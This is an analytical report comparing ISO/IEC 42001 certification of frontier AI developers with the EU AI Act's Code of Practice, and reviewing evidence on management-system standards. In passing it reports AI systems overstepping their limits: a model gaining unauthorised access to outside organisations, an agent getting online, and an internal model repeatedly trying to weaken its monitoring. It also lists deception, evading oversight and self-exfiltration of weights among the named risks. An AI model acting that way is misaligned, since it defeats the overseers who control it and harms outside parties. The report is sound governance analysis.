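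Anthropic's announcement presents the certification as independent validation that the company has a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, which is close to what an auditor checks. It also lists "Rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements. An auditor can establish that Anthropic has testing procedures and follows them, but the standard does not define "rigorous", and conformity does not show that Claude behaves as intended.

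The announcement also mentions the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as existing work that the certification builds on, but it does not state that the policy is part of the certified system. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes its external certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks", and a reader could take those frameworks to include the policy. Breaking the policy is a nonconformity only if the policy is part of the certified system.

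A three-year certificate from January 2025 would run until about January 2028. Anthropic has changed its policy several times since certification. If the certified system includes the policy, customers should ask which version the auditors last examined. The original audit also predates ISO/IEC 42006, which introduced rules on auditors' AI expertise in July 2025.

### OpenAI

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI has a certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated on 28 July, shows which business products are in scope for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names several ISO certifications, but not ISO/IEC 42001. However, *OpenAI* (2026), from the independent tracker StackPosture, recorded the certification as verified on 10 June 2026 and cited the portal as its source.

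OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page largely resolves the conflict. It displays a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified" and describes a management system that covers OpenAI's "consumer and business AI products and models". CEPA also lists OpenAI among certified companies. The compliance table may omit the standard because it shows coverage for each business product, whereas the AI management system also covers consumer products, but OpenAI does not explain the omission.

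OpenAI's security page names neither the certification body nor any dates. Beside the badge, OpenAI states that it "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, while the entry above explicitly mentions ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701 certifications. A company can run a system designed to meet the standard without being certified. Only the badge supports the claim of certification, so a customer should ask for the certificate.

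OpenAI describes the broadest scope of the five companies, because it includes models as well as products and names its roles as AI producer and AI provider. In ISO's vocabulary, a producer develops AI systems and a provider supplies them, so the management system should cover at least some model development. It is less clear whether the phrase "consumer and business" also limits the word "models". If it does, the scope might leave out a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

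The description also omits the role of AI customer, which in ISO's terms includes an organisation that itself uses AI. The scope could therefore exclude the use of unreleased models by OpenAI's staff. None of the five companies' public descriptions mentions internal deployment, although the certificates may be more specific.

### Other evidence about a developer

A certificate is one of several documents a buyer might receive. The table shows what each could add to the buyer's knowledge of the example developer's new model.

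| Evidence | What a buyer could learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a process for assessing and approving such models, if they are in scope | No results for any model |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | How well the company's controls protected the service and its data over a set period | No test of what the model can do |
| System card | The model's test results, its safeguards and the company's conclusions | The company writes it |
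| Outside model evaluation | Whether independent experts reach the same conclusions | Limited access, redactions and few evaluators |
| Illinois audit | An independent auditor's findings about the developer, as far as they become public | Starts in 2028 |

In a SOC 2 Type 2 examination, an independent auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. OpenAI's latest report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. Unlike an ISO certificate, the report shows customers which months the auditor examined. But the Hugging Face incident happened in July 2026, after that period ended, and began in OpenAI's research environment, whereas the report covers products and services.

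A system card addresses severe risk much more directly than an ISO certificate does. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, includes a conclusion about the threshold for automated AI research. Readers can examine the evidence for that conclusion and dispute it, which they can't do with an ISO certificate because it contains no conclusion about a model.

Outside evaluators can then test the developer's account, as METR did for GPT-5. For the example developer's new model, a buyer worried about biological weapons should give most weight to the system card and an outside evaluation. The certificate is more useful as evidence about how the company will handle its next model, which has no test results yet.

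An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. ISO certification is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an auditor's questions can let its certificate lapse, but it will not be able to avoid the Illinois audits that way. Buyers should not assume that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will satisfy the law. The value of the new audits will depend partly on whether auditors can question a developer's thresholds or only check that the developer followed them.

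### Questions for a certified developer

Certification bodies must keep most of what they learn confidential unless the client consents or the law requires disclosure. A buyer therefore has to put most questions to the developer, while a regulator may have the power to demand the audit report. Either could start with these:

- Who issued the certificate, who accredits that body for ISO/IEC 42001, and does the issuer list the certificate as active?
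- Does the scope include training runs, research models and staff use of unreleased models? Which released models does it leave out?
- Can we read the Statement of Applicability? Which controls have you excluded, and which have you added for biological misuse, cyberattacks and misalignment?
- Is your frontier safety framework part of the certified system, and which version did the auditors last examine?
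- Which model releases did they examine, and which have you made since?
- What nonconformities did they find, and have you corrected them?
- What information did you withhold from the auditors?
- Who outside the company has tested the model we plan to use, and what did they conclude about your capability thresholds?

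## Comparing the standard with the EU Code of Practice

If the example developer sells its API in Europe, it also has legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The EU Code shows developers how to meet those duties, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the severe risks that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to each company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

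### Coverage, legal standing and signatories

The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The chapter covers models rather than the products built on them, but a developer must consider the software and tools that people could reasonably be expected to connect to a model.

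Companies must comply with the Act, but they can choose whether to sign the Code. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, and other companies must do so by other means. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.AI are not on the list.

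### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers only on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

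The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

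By October, the AI Office had asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny (*EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

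Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Dhiman notes that the Act's obligations apply to placing AI on the market and using it, whereas OpenAI did not plan to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. The Code covers development before a model goes on sale, but that does not settle whether the Act covers a model that will never be sold. The example developer's internal model could therefore fall outside both regimes, because the company can leave it out of the certification scope and the Act may not apply to it.

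### The ten commitments and the nearest clauses

| Code commitment | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Safety and security framework | 5.2, 6.1, 6.3 | The Code specifies the contents and requires the company to send the framework to the AI Office |
| 2 Risk identification | 6.1.2, 6.1.4 | The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess |
| 3 Risk analysis | 6.1.2, 9.1, A.6.2.4 | The Code requires state-of-the-art model evaluations and normally outside evaluators |
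| 4 Acceptance of risk | 6.1.1, 6.1.2, 6.1.3 | The Code requires measurable tiers, a safety margin and a decision on whether to proceed |
| 5 Safety mitigations | 6.1.3, Annex A | The Code requires safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them |
| 6 Security mitigations | 6.1.3 | The Code specifies attackers and lists protections for model weights |
| 7 Model Reports | 7.5, 8.2 | The standard requires records, but no report to a regulator |
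| 8 Responsibilities | 5.1, 5.3, 7.1, A.3.2, A.3.3 | Similar, but the Code goes further in separating oversight from product work |
| 9 Serious incidents | 10.2, A.8.4 | The Code sets deadlines for telling the authorities |
| 10 Documentation and transparency | 7.5 | The Code requires ten-year retention of key documents and, where necessary, public summaries |

Every commitment in the Code has some counterpart in the standard, so a certified company would already have something to build on. The Code's extra requirements mostly concern what a company must find out about its model and whom it must tell.

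### Named risks and the decision to proceed

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control much as OpenAI does, and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes.

The Code's appendix lists 37 potential risk sources, compared with seven in Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001. The Code's list includes misalignment with human intent, the ability to evade oversight and collusion between models. If the example developer left misalignment out of its risk assessment, an ISO auditor would have to base an objection on the general wording of clause 6.1.2, whereas the AI Office could cite the appendix.

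The four risks are a minimum. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

For each of the four, the company defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also apply a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that might fail. It can continue developing, selling or using the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as withholding or withdrawing the model and adding safeguards, then assess the risks again. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, lets designated managers accept whatever risk remains.

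The lax criteria that one of the example developer's teams proposed would be harder to defend under the Code. The team could not test only the release version, because the Code requires elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could achieve. Volunteers using the version trained not to refuse scored 17 points above the best competing model, which is below the lax limit of 20. But the team would also need a safety margin. A margin of 5 points would lower the effective limit to 15, which the model would exceed, though it would pass with a margin of 2 points.

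The Code does not specify the size of the margin, so the company could choose the smaller one. It would have to justify that choice to the AI Office, which can order changes. An ISO auditor has no comparable power over the limit.

### Model evaluations and outside evaluators

The Code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The company must minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Its evaluation teams need adequate computing power, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

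Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The company can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that already qualifies as a safe reference. It can also skip it if it searched early and could not find anyone suitable, but it must then treat the lack of outside testing as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

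After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, again unless the similar-safety exception applies. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent requirements.

### Security goals

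The Code requires a company to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code describes the latter as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, working for several months with up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. Insiders can be AI models as well as people, so the goal covers a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

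The Code then lists specific protections. The company should keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can access them, and check those permissions at least every six months. It can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company decides all of this through its own risk treatment. Even an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would not show that the company could withstand these particular attackers.

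The security commitment no longer applies to a model once its weights are public, so it would not cover the example developer's open-weight model. It also exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But open models trail the frontier by only months, so a developer's older models could soon be exempt.

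### Model Reports and their updates

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that reasoning. It must include the relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also covers how the company has used the model to develop or evaluate other models, which an ISO audit limited to the API might miss.

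A company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. It can take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and provides an interim report.

The company must update the report if its justification no longer holds. Possible triggers include further training, access to new tools, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and better evaluation methods. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must complete any resulting update before putting the changed version on sale. Clause 8.2 of the standard has a similar trigger, but leaves the company more freedom to decide which changes are significant.

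The Code normally requires developers to provide an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. This deadline would seldom affect the example developer, which releases a new flagship every four months and must assess each one before release. It would matter more if the company stopped releasing models but kept adding tools to an existing one.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

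The Code's deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

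The company must update its initial report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Control A.8.4 of the standard, on telling users about incidents, sets no deadline and does not require the company to notify a regulator.

A short reporting deadline does not help if the company is slow to notice an incident. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two critical incidents, and the Code's deadlines would not have started until it knew about them. The example developer's internal model made four confirmed attempts to weaken monitoring. These would probably count as near misses, which the Code treats as possible reasons to reassess the risk but does not require companies to report individually.

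### Where the standard asks for as much or more

ISO/IEC 42001 has stronger rules on internal audit than the Code, because clause 9.2 requires impartial audits. The Code requires internal assurance but refers to an internal audit function only "if available". After a model goes on sale, a signatory must assess at least every 12 months whether its framework is adequate and whether the signatory has followed it, but the Code does not expressly require impartial assessors. The Code also has no counterpart to the certification auditor, who returns every year even if nothing has gone wrong.

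The standard's rules on corrective action are also broader, because clause 10.2 applies to every nonconformity. The Code requires a root cause analysis after a serious incident. When a company fails to follow the framework, the Code requires it to record the reasons and plan a remedy if further lapses are likely.

The standard's competence requirement (clause 7.2) covers everyone whose work affects the organisation's AI performance. The Code's guidance on qualifications covers only model evaluators, but it is more demanding, with indicators such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience in the field.

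Both the standard and the Code require developers to keep improving. Clause 10.1 of the standard covers the whole management system, including areas that have little to do with severe risks. The Code sets a higher bar for a narrower set of activities, requiring the safety framework to remain at least state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice.

The standard also covers ordinary harms better. A pharmacy chatbot that gives one customer the wrong dose, or a hiring product that ranks women lower, belongs in an ISO impact assessment. The Safety and Security chapter would cover such failures only if they amounted to a systemic risk.

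### The example developer on the day of certification

Suppose the example developer receives its API-only certificate on 7 December 2026. It has signed the Code, its flagship models fall under the Safety and Security chapter, and it plans to release the new model in February 2027. It can use much of its paperwork for both the standard and the Code.

| Existing record | Use under ISO/IEC 42001 | Use under the Code | What the Code would add |
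|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | AI policy and risk criteria | Commitment 1 | Justified tiers and forecasts of when models will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Misalignment entry in the risk register | Risk assessment | Commitments 2 and 3 | A fuller loss-of-control scenario and an estimate of probability and severity |
| Uplift study | Verification and validation | Commitments 3 and 7 | Outside testing and random samples of the results |
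| Approval of remaining risk | Risk treatment | Commitments 4 and 7 | A safety margin and the conditions that would overturn the decision |
| Incident plan | Communication with users | Commitment 9 | Contacts and deadlines for reporting to the authorities |
| Internal audit report | Performance evaluation | Commitments 1 and 8 | An assessment of whether the framework will suit the next 12 months |

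The Code accepts qualitative estimates such as "moderate", so the developer could fill in the likelihood field that its risk register leaves open. That would satisfy the format without improving the underlying evidence.

If the company had prepared only for certification, it would still have several duties to meet on 7 December:

- It has not given the AI Office its framework, or Model Reports for the flagships already on sale that need them.
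- It has no Security Goal, and the research cluster that stores the new model's weights is outside the certified scope.
- Its staff have no procedure for reporting a serious incident to the AI Office within the Code's deadlines.
- No outside evaluator has tested the new model.

The last of these could delay the release. The Code gives a 20-business-day public call as an example of how to look for evaluators, and the tests might take another 20 business days. If the developer started both steps as early as possible, it would finish at the end of January, not allowing for Christmas. The new model's own report is not yet due, but the developer would have to write it while the tests were still running.

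### Why a certificate gives no presumption of conformity

Under EU law, if a company complies with a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request, and this "presumption of conformity" applies once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Article 55 of the AI Act provides for harmonised standards covering models with systemic risk, and lets companies rely on a code of practice until one exists.

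ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act. CEN adopted it as a European standard, but adoption alone does not give it that status. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, accepted the proposal to adopt it by 21 votes to none, with five abstentions. The committee was already drafting a separate quality management standard for the Act. That standard is for providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, so it would not provide a harmonised standard for frontier models either.

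Even if ISO/IEC 42001 were harmonised, it would give a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covered. The standard's current text could not support a presumption that a company had tested its model adequately or reported serious incidents to the AI Office.

A European standard for general-purpose models still seems some way off. An EU forum's recommendations for the 2026 standards programme, endorsed in July 2025, included general-purpose AI, but inclusion in the programme is not a formal request for a standard. ETUC's September 2025 list of JTC 21's projects covered subjects such as risk management, bias, datasets and cybersecurity, but contained no standard dedicated to general-purpose models. The Commission's page on the Code still directs providers of the most advanced models to the Safety and Security chapter.

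ISO certification can still help in a smaller way. The Code recognises that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions. The example developer could use its audit records as evidence that it has assigned responsibilities and given people the resources they need, but it would have to demonstrate the rest separately.

### Criticisms of the Code

The Code shares one of the standard's main weaknesses in letting companies set their own risk tiers and judge whether the risk is acceptable. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from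 the market.

Unredacted reports are useful only if officials have the time and expertise to challenge them. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that the Commission faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The AI Office has begun to use its powers, but an information request does not show that the Office can judge a biological-weapons evaluation better than the company that ran it.

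Some of the Code's central terms are also hard to apply. It requires "appropriate" measures and "state-of-the-art" methods in a field where experts often disagree about both. More than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to interpret Commitment 8 alone, and found that the definition of responsibilities most needed clarification. Broad terms let the expected methods change without revising the Code, but they make it harder for a company to know when it has done enough.

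The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models could let a weak assessment of one model carry over to another. A model released before the Code can serve as the safe reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment, provided the company understands it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Another model can then avoid outside evaluation if it scores similarly on lightweight benchmarks and has no known differences that materially raise the risk. This saves unnecessary work on minor variants, but it relies on the company having judged the older model correctly.

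The public may also learn little. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. A customer of the example developer could therefore know that it had signed the Code and held an ISO certificate, but not see enough evidence to judge the new model.

Developers could reasonably complain that the Code demands too much reporting. A company that improves its models every few weeks may have to update reports repeatedly, and the staff who write them are often the people who understand the risks. The Code reduces this burden by letting companies reuse assessments that are still appropriate and by simplifying the rules for smaller firms.

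Finally, Marta Ziosi was the lead author on the surveys that found gaps in existing risk management standards, and she was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Her expertise was a good reason to involve her, but because she worked on both, the Code's agreement with those surveys is not independent evidence that either has identified the right requirements.

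## Judging whether documented governance reduces risk

ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU Code both require companies to document how they will manage risk and record what they did. This documentation reduces risk only if it changes what a company does. There are good reasons to think it can, and researchers have tested the idea on older management standards, though mostly for harms far more common than an AI catastrophe.

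### How roles and records could prevent a failure

Naming an owner for a risk can save time in an emergency. If one person on each shift has the authority to halt a run, staff don't have to search for somebody to decide. When an OpenAI agent got online in September 2026, a person was checking the alert within 20 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the agent. OpenAI may have had such an owner, and the delay may have had another cause. Naming an owner helps less if halting a run hurts that person, for example by making them miss a launch date.

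Records made before the outcome is known make it harder for a company to change its criteria to suit the result. If the example developer's managers had approved the 2023 baseline before the uplift study, the records would show any later switch to a more convenient one, and someone would have to defend the change.

An internal auditor who reads each release file could notice that dangerous-capability tests are missing and object before launch, without waiting for the certification body's yearly visit. That auditor should not report to the head of product.

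Corrective action is meant to stop a failure from happening again. When the internal model weakens its monitoring, the company can quickly restore the setting. Clause 10.2 also requires the company to look for the cause and for similar failures, which might lead it to the training reward and to other models trained the same way. But corrective action starts only after the first failure, so it can't prevent the harm if that failure is a biological attack.

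Protected reporting can reveal problems that don't appear in the records. Suppose testers stop trying to elicit dangerous abilities two days early because of a launch date, then log the results as final. The dates and signatures will be in order. Only the testers know what happened, and they are more likely to speak up if they can't be fired for it.

Outsiders can also compare what a company promised with what it did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A draft of the framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber abilities. The final version, published in August, no longer contained them. Outsiders noticed both problems but did not prevent them. California's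 SB 53 gives such findings more force by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

These mechanisms are better at catching departures from a plan than at catching a bad plan, such as the example developer's lax criteria.

### Injury rates at certified workplaces

Workplace safety is a good test of whether certified management systems reduce harm, because injuries are common and employers record them. The relevant studies cover ISO 9001, the quality standard, and OHSAS 18001, a health and safety standard that became the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, both prescribe processes but don't set the results a company must achieve.

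Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 California companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. The working-paper version also reports that, among the survivors, injury rates fell slightly at the adopters but total injury costs did not. The standard may have prevented mainly the less expensive injuries. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so a small effect is unsurprising.

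*From Quality Control to Labor Protection*, which covers 92 countries from 1993 to 2012, also found a small effect. A 1% increase in a country's ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% lower injury rate, so doubling them would be associated with a fall of about 3%. National totals can't show whether the certified workplaces were the ones that became safer.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024). *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* combined certification bodies' private records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It estimated that OHSAS 18001 certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. The research covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, which published OHSAS 18001 and sells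 certification.

Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, then compared how injuries changed in each group. Suppose both groups start with an average of 10 injuries a year, and later the uncertified workplaces average 8 and the certified ones 6.4. Injuries at certified workplaces fell by 36%, but some of that drop would have happened without certification. The estimated effect of certification is 1 − (6.4 ÷ 8), or a 20% reduction.

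This method is necessary to address selection bias, because companies that choose certification differ from those that don't. Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces seeking certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Bureau Veritas, another certification body, reports from the same study that each case serious enough to require days off work was associated with 36% lower odds of adopting the standard. In a simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces, this existing difference in safety would have looked like an effect of certification.

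Matching and before-and-after comparison remove much, but not all, of this bias. A new plant manager might seek certification and replace the most dangerous machines in the same year. The estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of replacing the machines.

A larger study from Spain, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), is less encouraging. It used a national survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 were certified.

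| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In this comparison, only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and it favoured the uncertified firms. After adjusting for industry and size, certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents. But certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms.

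The study looked at firms at only one point in time, so it can't show whether they became safer after certification. It also found selection bias in the opposite direction from the American study, with certification more common in industries that had more accidents, both minor and serious. The two findings are compatible, because dangerous industries may be under more pressure to get certified, while the safer workplaces within an industry may find certification easier.

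The death figures are also fragile. They are averages of each firm's rate, so a single death at a firm with ten employees counts as 100 per 1,000. That one death adds 100 ÷ 1,898, or about 0.053, to the average for the 1,898 certified firms, which is more than the whole average for the uncertified firms. A few deaths at small companies could account for most of the gap, so the table is poor evidence that certification makes fatal accidents more or less likely.

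### When certified firms don't follow their own procedures

Companies can hold a certificate while daily work goes on much as before, which researchers call decoupling. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) examined nine Canadian industrial sites that had been certified to ISO's environmental standard for at least two years, including paper mills, a mine and an aluminium plant. He used site visits, internal documents and 82 interviews with managers, environmental specialists and other employees.

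At most of the nine sites, daily practice remained partly disconnected from the written system, and employees generally understood that system only vaguely. Rigorous compliance often brought real improvements, but these were mainly technical and administrative. Nine sites are too few to establish how common this disconnect is. But all nine were certified, so where it existed, auditors had either missed it or accepted it.

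The sites' reasons for seeking certification may help explain this. Most managers and specialists said head office had asked for it. Customers had apparently not required it for new contracts, but a large majority of interviewees saw it as an immediate marketing advantage. A frontier developer that wants a certificate mainly to reassure customers has a similar motive.

Boiral's review of other research on ISO 14001 found mixed results. Some studies, including one by Potoski and Prakash, found that certification strengthened compliance with environmental regulations, while others cast doubt on whether it improved environmental performance. The studies may disagree partly because they average firms that use the standard seriously with firms that don't. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues conclude from later work that the effect of such standards largely depends on how a company implements them,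 particularly how involved its managers and employees are.

Customers can influence that choice. In *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply according to their capabilities, their customers' preferences and monitoring, and the penalties they expected from customers. This is discouraging for frontier AI, where most customers see only the certificate and few could tell whether a developer had tested its model properly. A government department or a large bank that asks for the audit report, and is willing to buy elsewhere, might have more effect.

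An auditor can look for decoupling by talking to people outside the compliance team. An engineer who works with the example developer's internal model every day should know what to do if the model tries to weaken its monitoring. If she has never heard of the reporting process, good documentation of it is weak evidence that it reduces risk.

### What carries over to rare, severe harms

Workplace injuries are frequent enough to learn from. A factory with dozens of minor accidents can change a procedure and see whether the number falls. Frontier developers have no comparable record of AI-enabled biological attacks, and Stelling and colleagues note that some harms from AI could be irreversible, which would leave little chance to improve by trial and error. Unlike factory machines, attackers also adapt to safety rules, and misaligned models might too.

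Preventing common accidents also does not necessarily prevent severe ones. A guard on a cutting machine protects fingers but does not prevent a gas leak. In California, injury rates fell but injury costs did not, and in Spain, certified firms had a slightly better record on minor accidents but not on deaths. Neither result is strong, but both are reasons not to apply the American figure of 20% to catastrophic risk.

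*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets. Safety improved after certification, and it improved more where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. A frontier developer's research network seems to fit that description, since the Hugging Face incident spread from a cyber test to another company's systems. The finding therefore makes the older evidence look more relevant, although the study covered manufacturers and their ordinary safety performance.

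The results probably apply best to a frontier developer's everyday lapses, such as late tests, unanswered alerts and missing approvals. These happen often enough for a management system to reduce them, much as it might reduce cuts and falls. The effect on catastrophic risk depends on how many catastrophes would begin with such a lapse. Better record-keeping alone would not have closed the network gap behind OpenAI's September incident.

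### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed how much twelve companies commit to in their published safety frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

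Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed the results for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best commitment made by any of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51% overall, with 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. Companies could improve their governance much more by copying one another, but they have few good examples to follow when deciding how much risk is acceptable.

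These scores describe documents, so a company with careful staff and a vague framework scores badly, while one that sets its capability thresholds far too high can still earn credit for having them. The choice of evidence makes a large difference. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Their assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so it misses the major changes of February 2026 and everything since.

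The table sets some of the weakest results against what ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

| Weak area | SaferAI's result | Would a certified management system correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Seven companies scored 0% | Yes, if the framework is part of the system (9.2) |
| Named risk owners | Eight scored 25% or less | Mostly: the company must assign responsibilities (5.3, A.3.2) |
| Channels for raising concerns | Eight scored 10% or less | Mostly: a process is required (A.3.3), but protection from reprisals is only guidance |
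| Executive risk officer | Median of 0% | Partly: someone must be responsible for the system, but can be junior (5.3) |
| Search for unknown risks | None above 10% | Partly: the company must identify risks (6.1.2), but need not do open-ended testing |
| Risk tolerance | None above 22% | Partly: the company needs risk criteria (6.1.1), but not numbers |
| Numerical limits for misuse safeguards | None above 10% | No |
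| Assurance against loss of control | Median of 6% | No |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All scored 0% | No |

Certification would help most with governance, where companies already have good examples to follow, and least with technical questions that nobody has answered well. Help with governance is still useful. Stelling and colleagues argue that independent oversight can stop commercial pressure from overriding safety, and that its absence will matter more as models become more capable.

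But a company can be certified without improving its framework. Amazon scored 0% on internal audit, although Amazon Web Services is certified to a standard that requires internal audits. Amazon may audit its safety framework without saying so in the document, or its audits may cover only the certified cloud services.

### Measuring the effect of ISO/IEC 42001

There is little evidence about ISO/IEC 42001 itself. In *CORTEX*, a proposed method for scoring AI risks, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) cite two empirical studies of the standard's adoption, one in logistics and one in clinical settings. The benefits they describe are resilience, reputation and customer trust, which are not safety outcomes. One of the studies dates from 2024, so it could draw on at most a year of experience with the standard.

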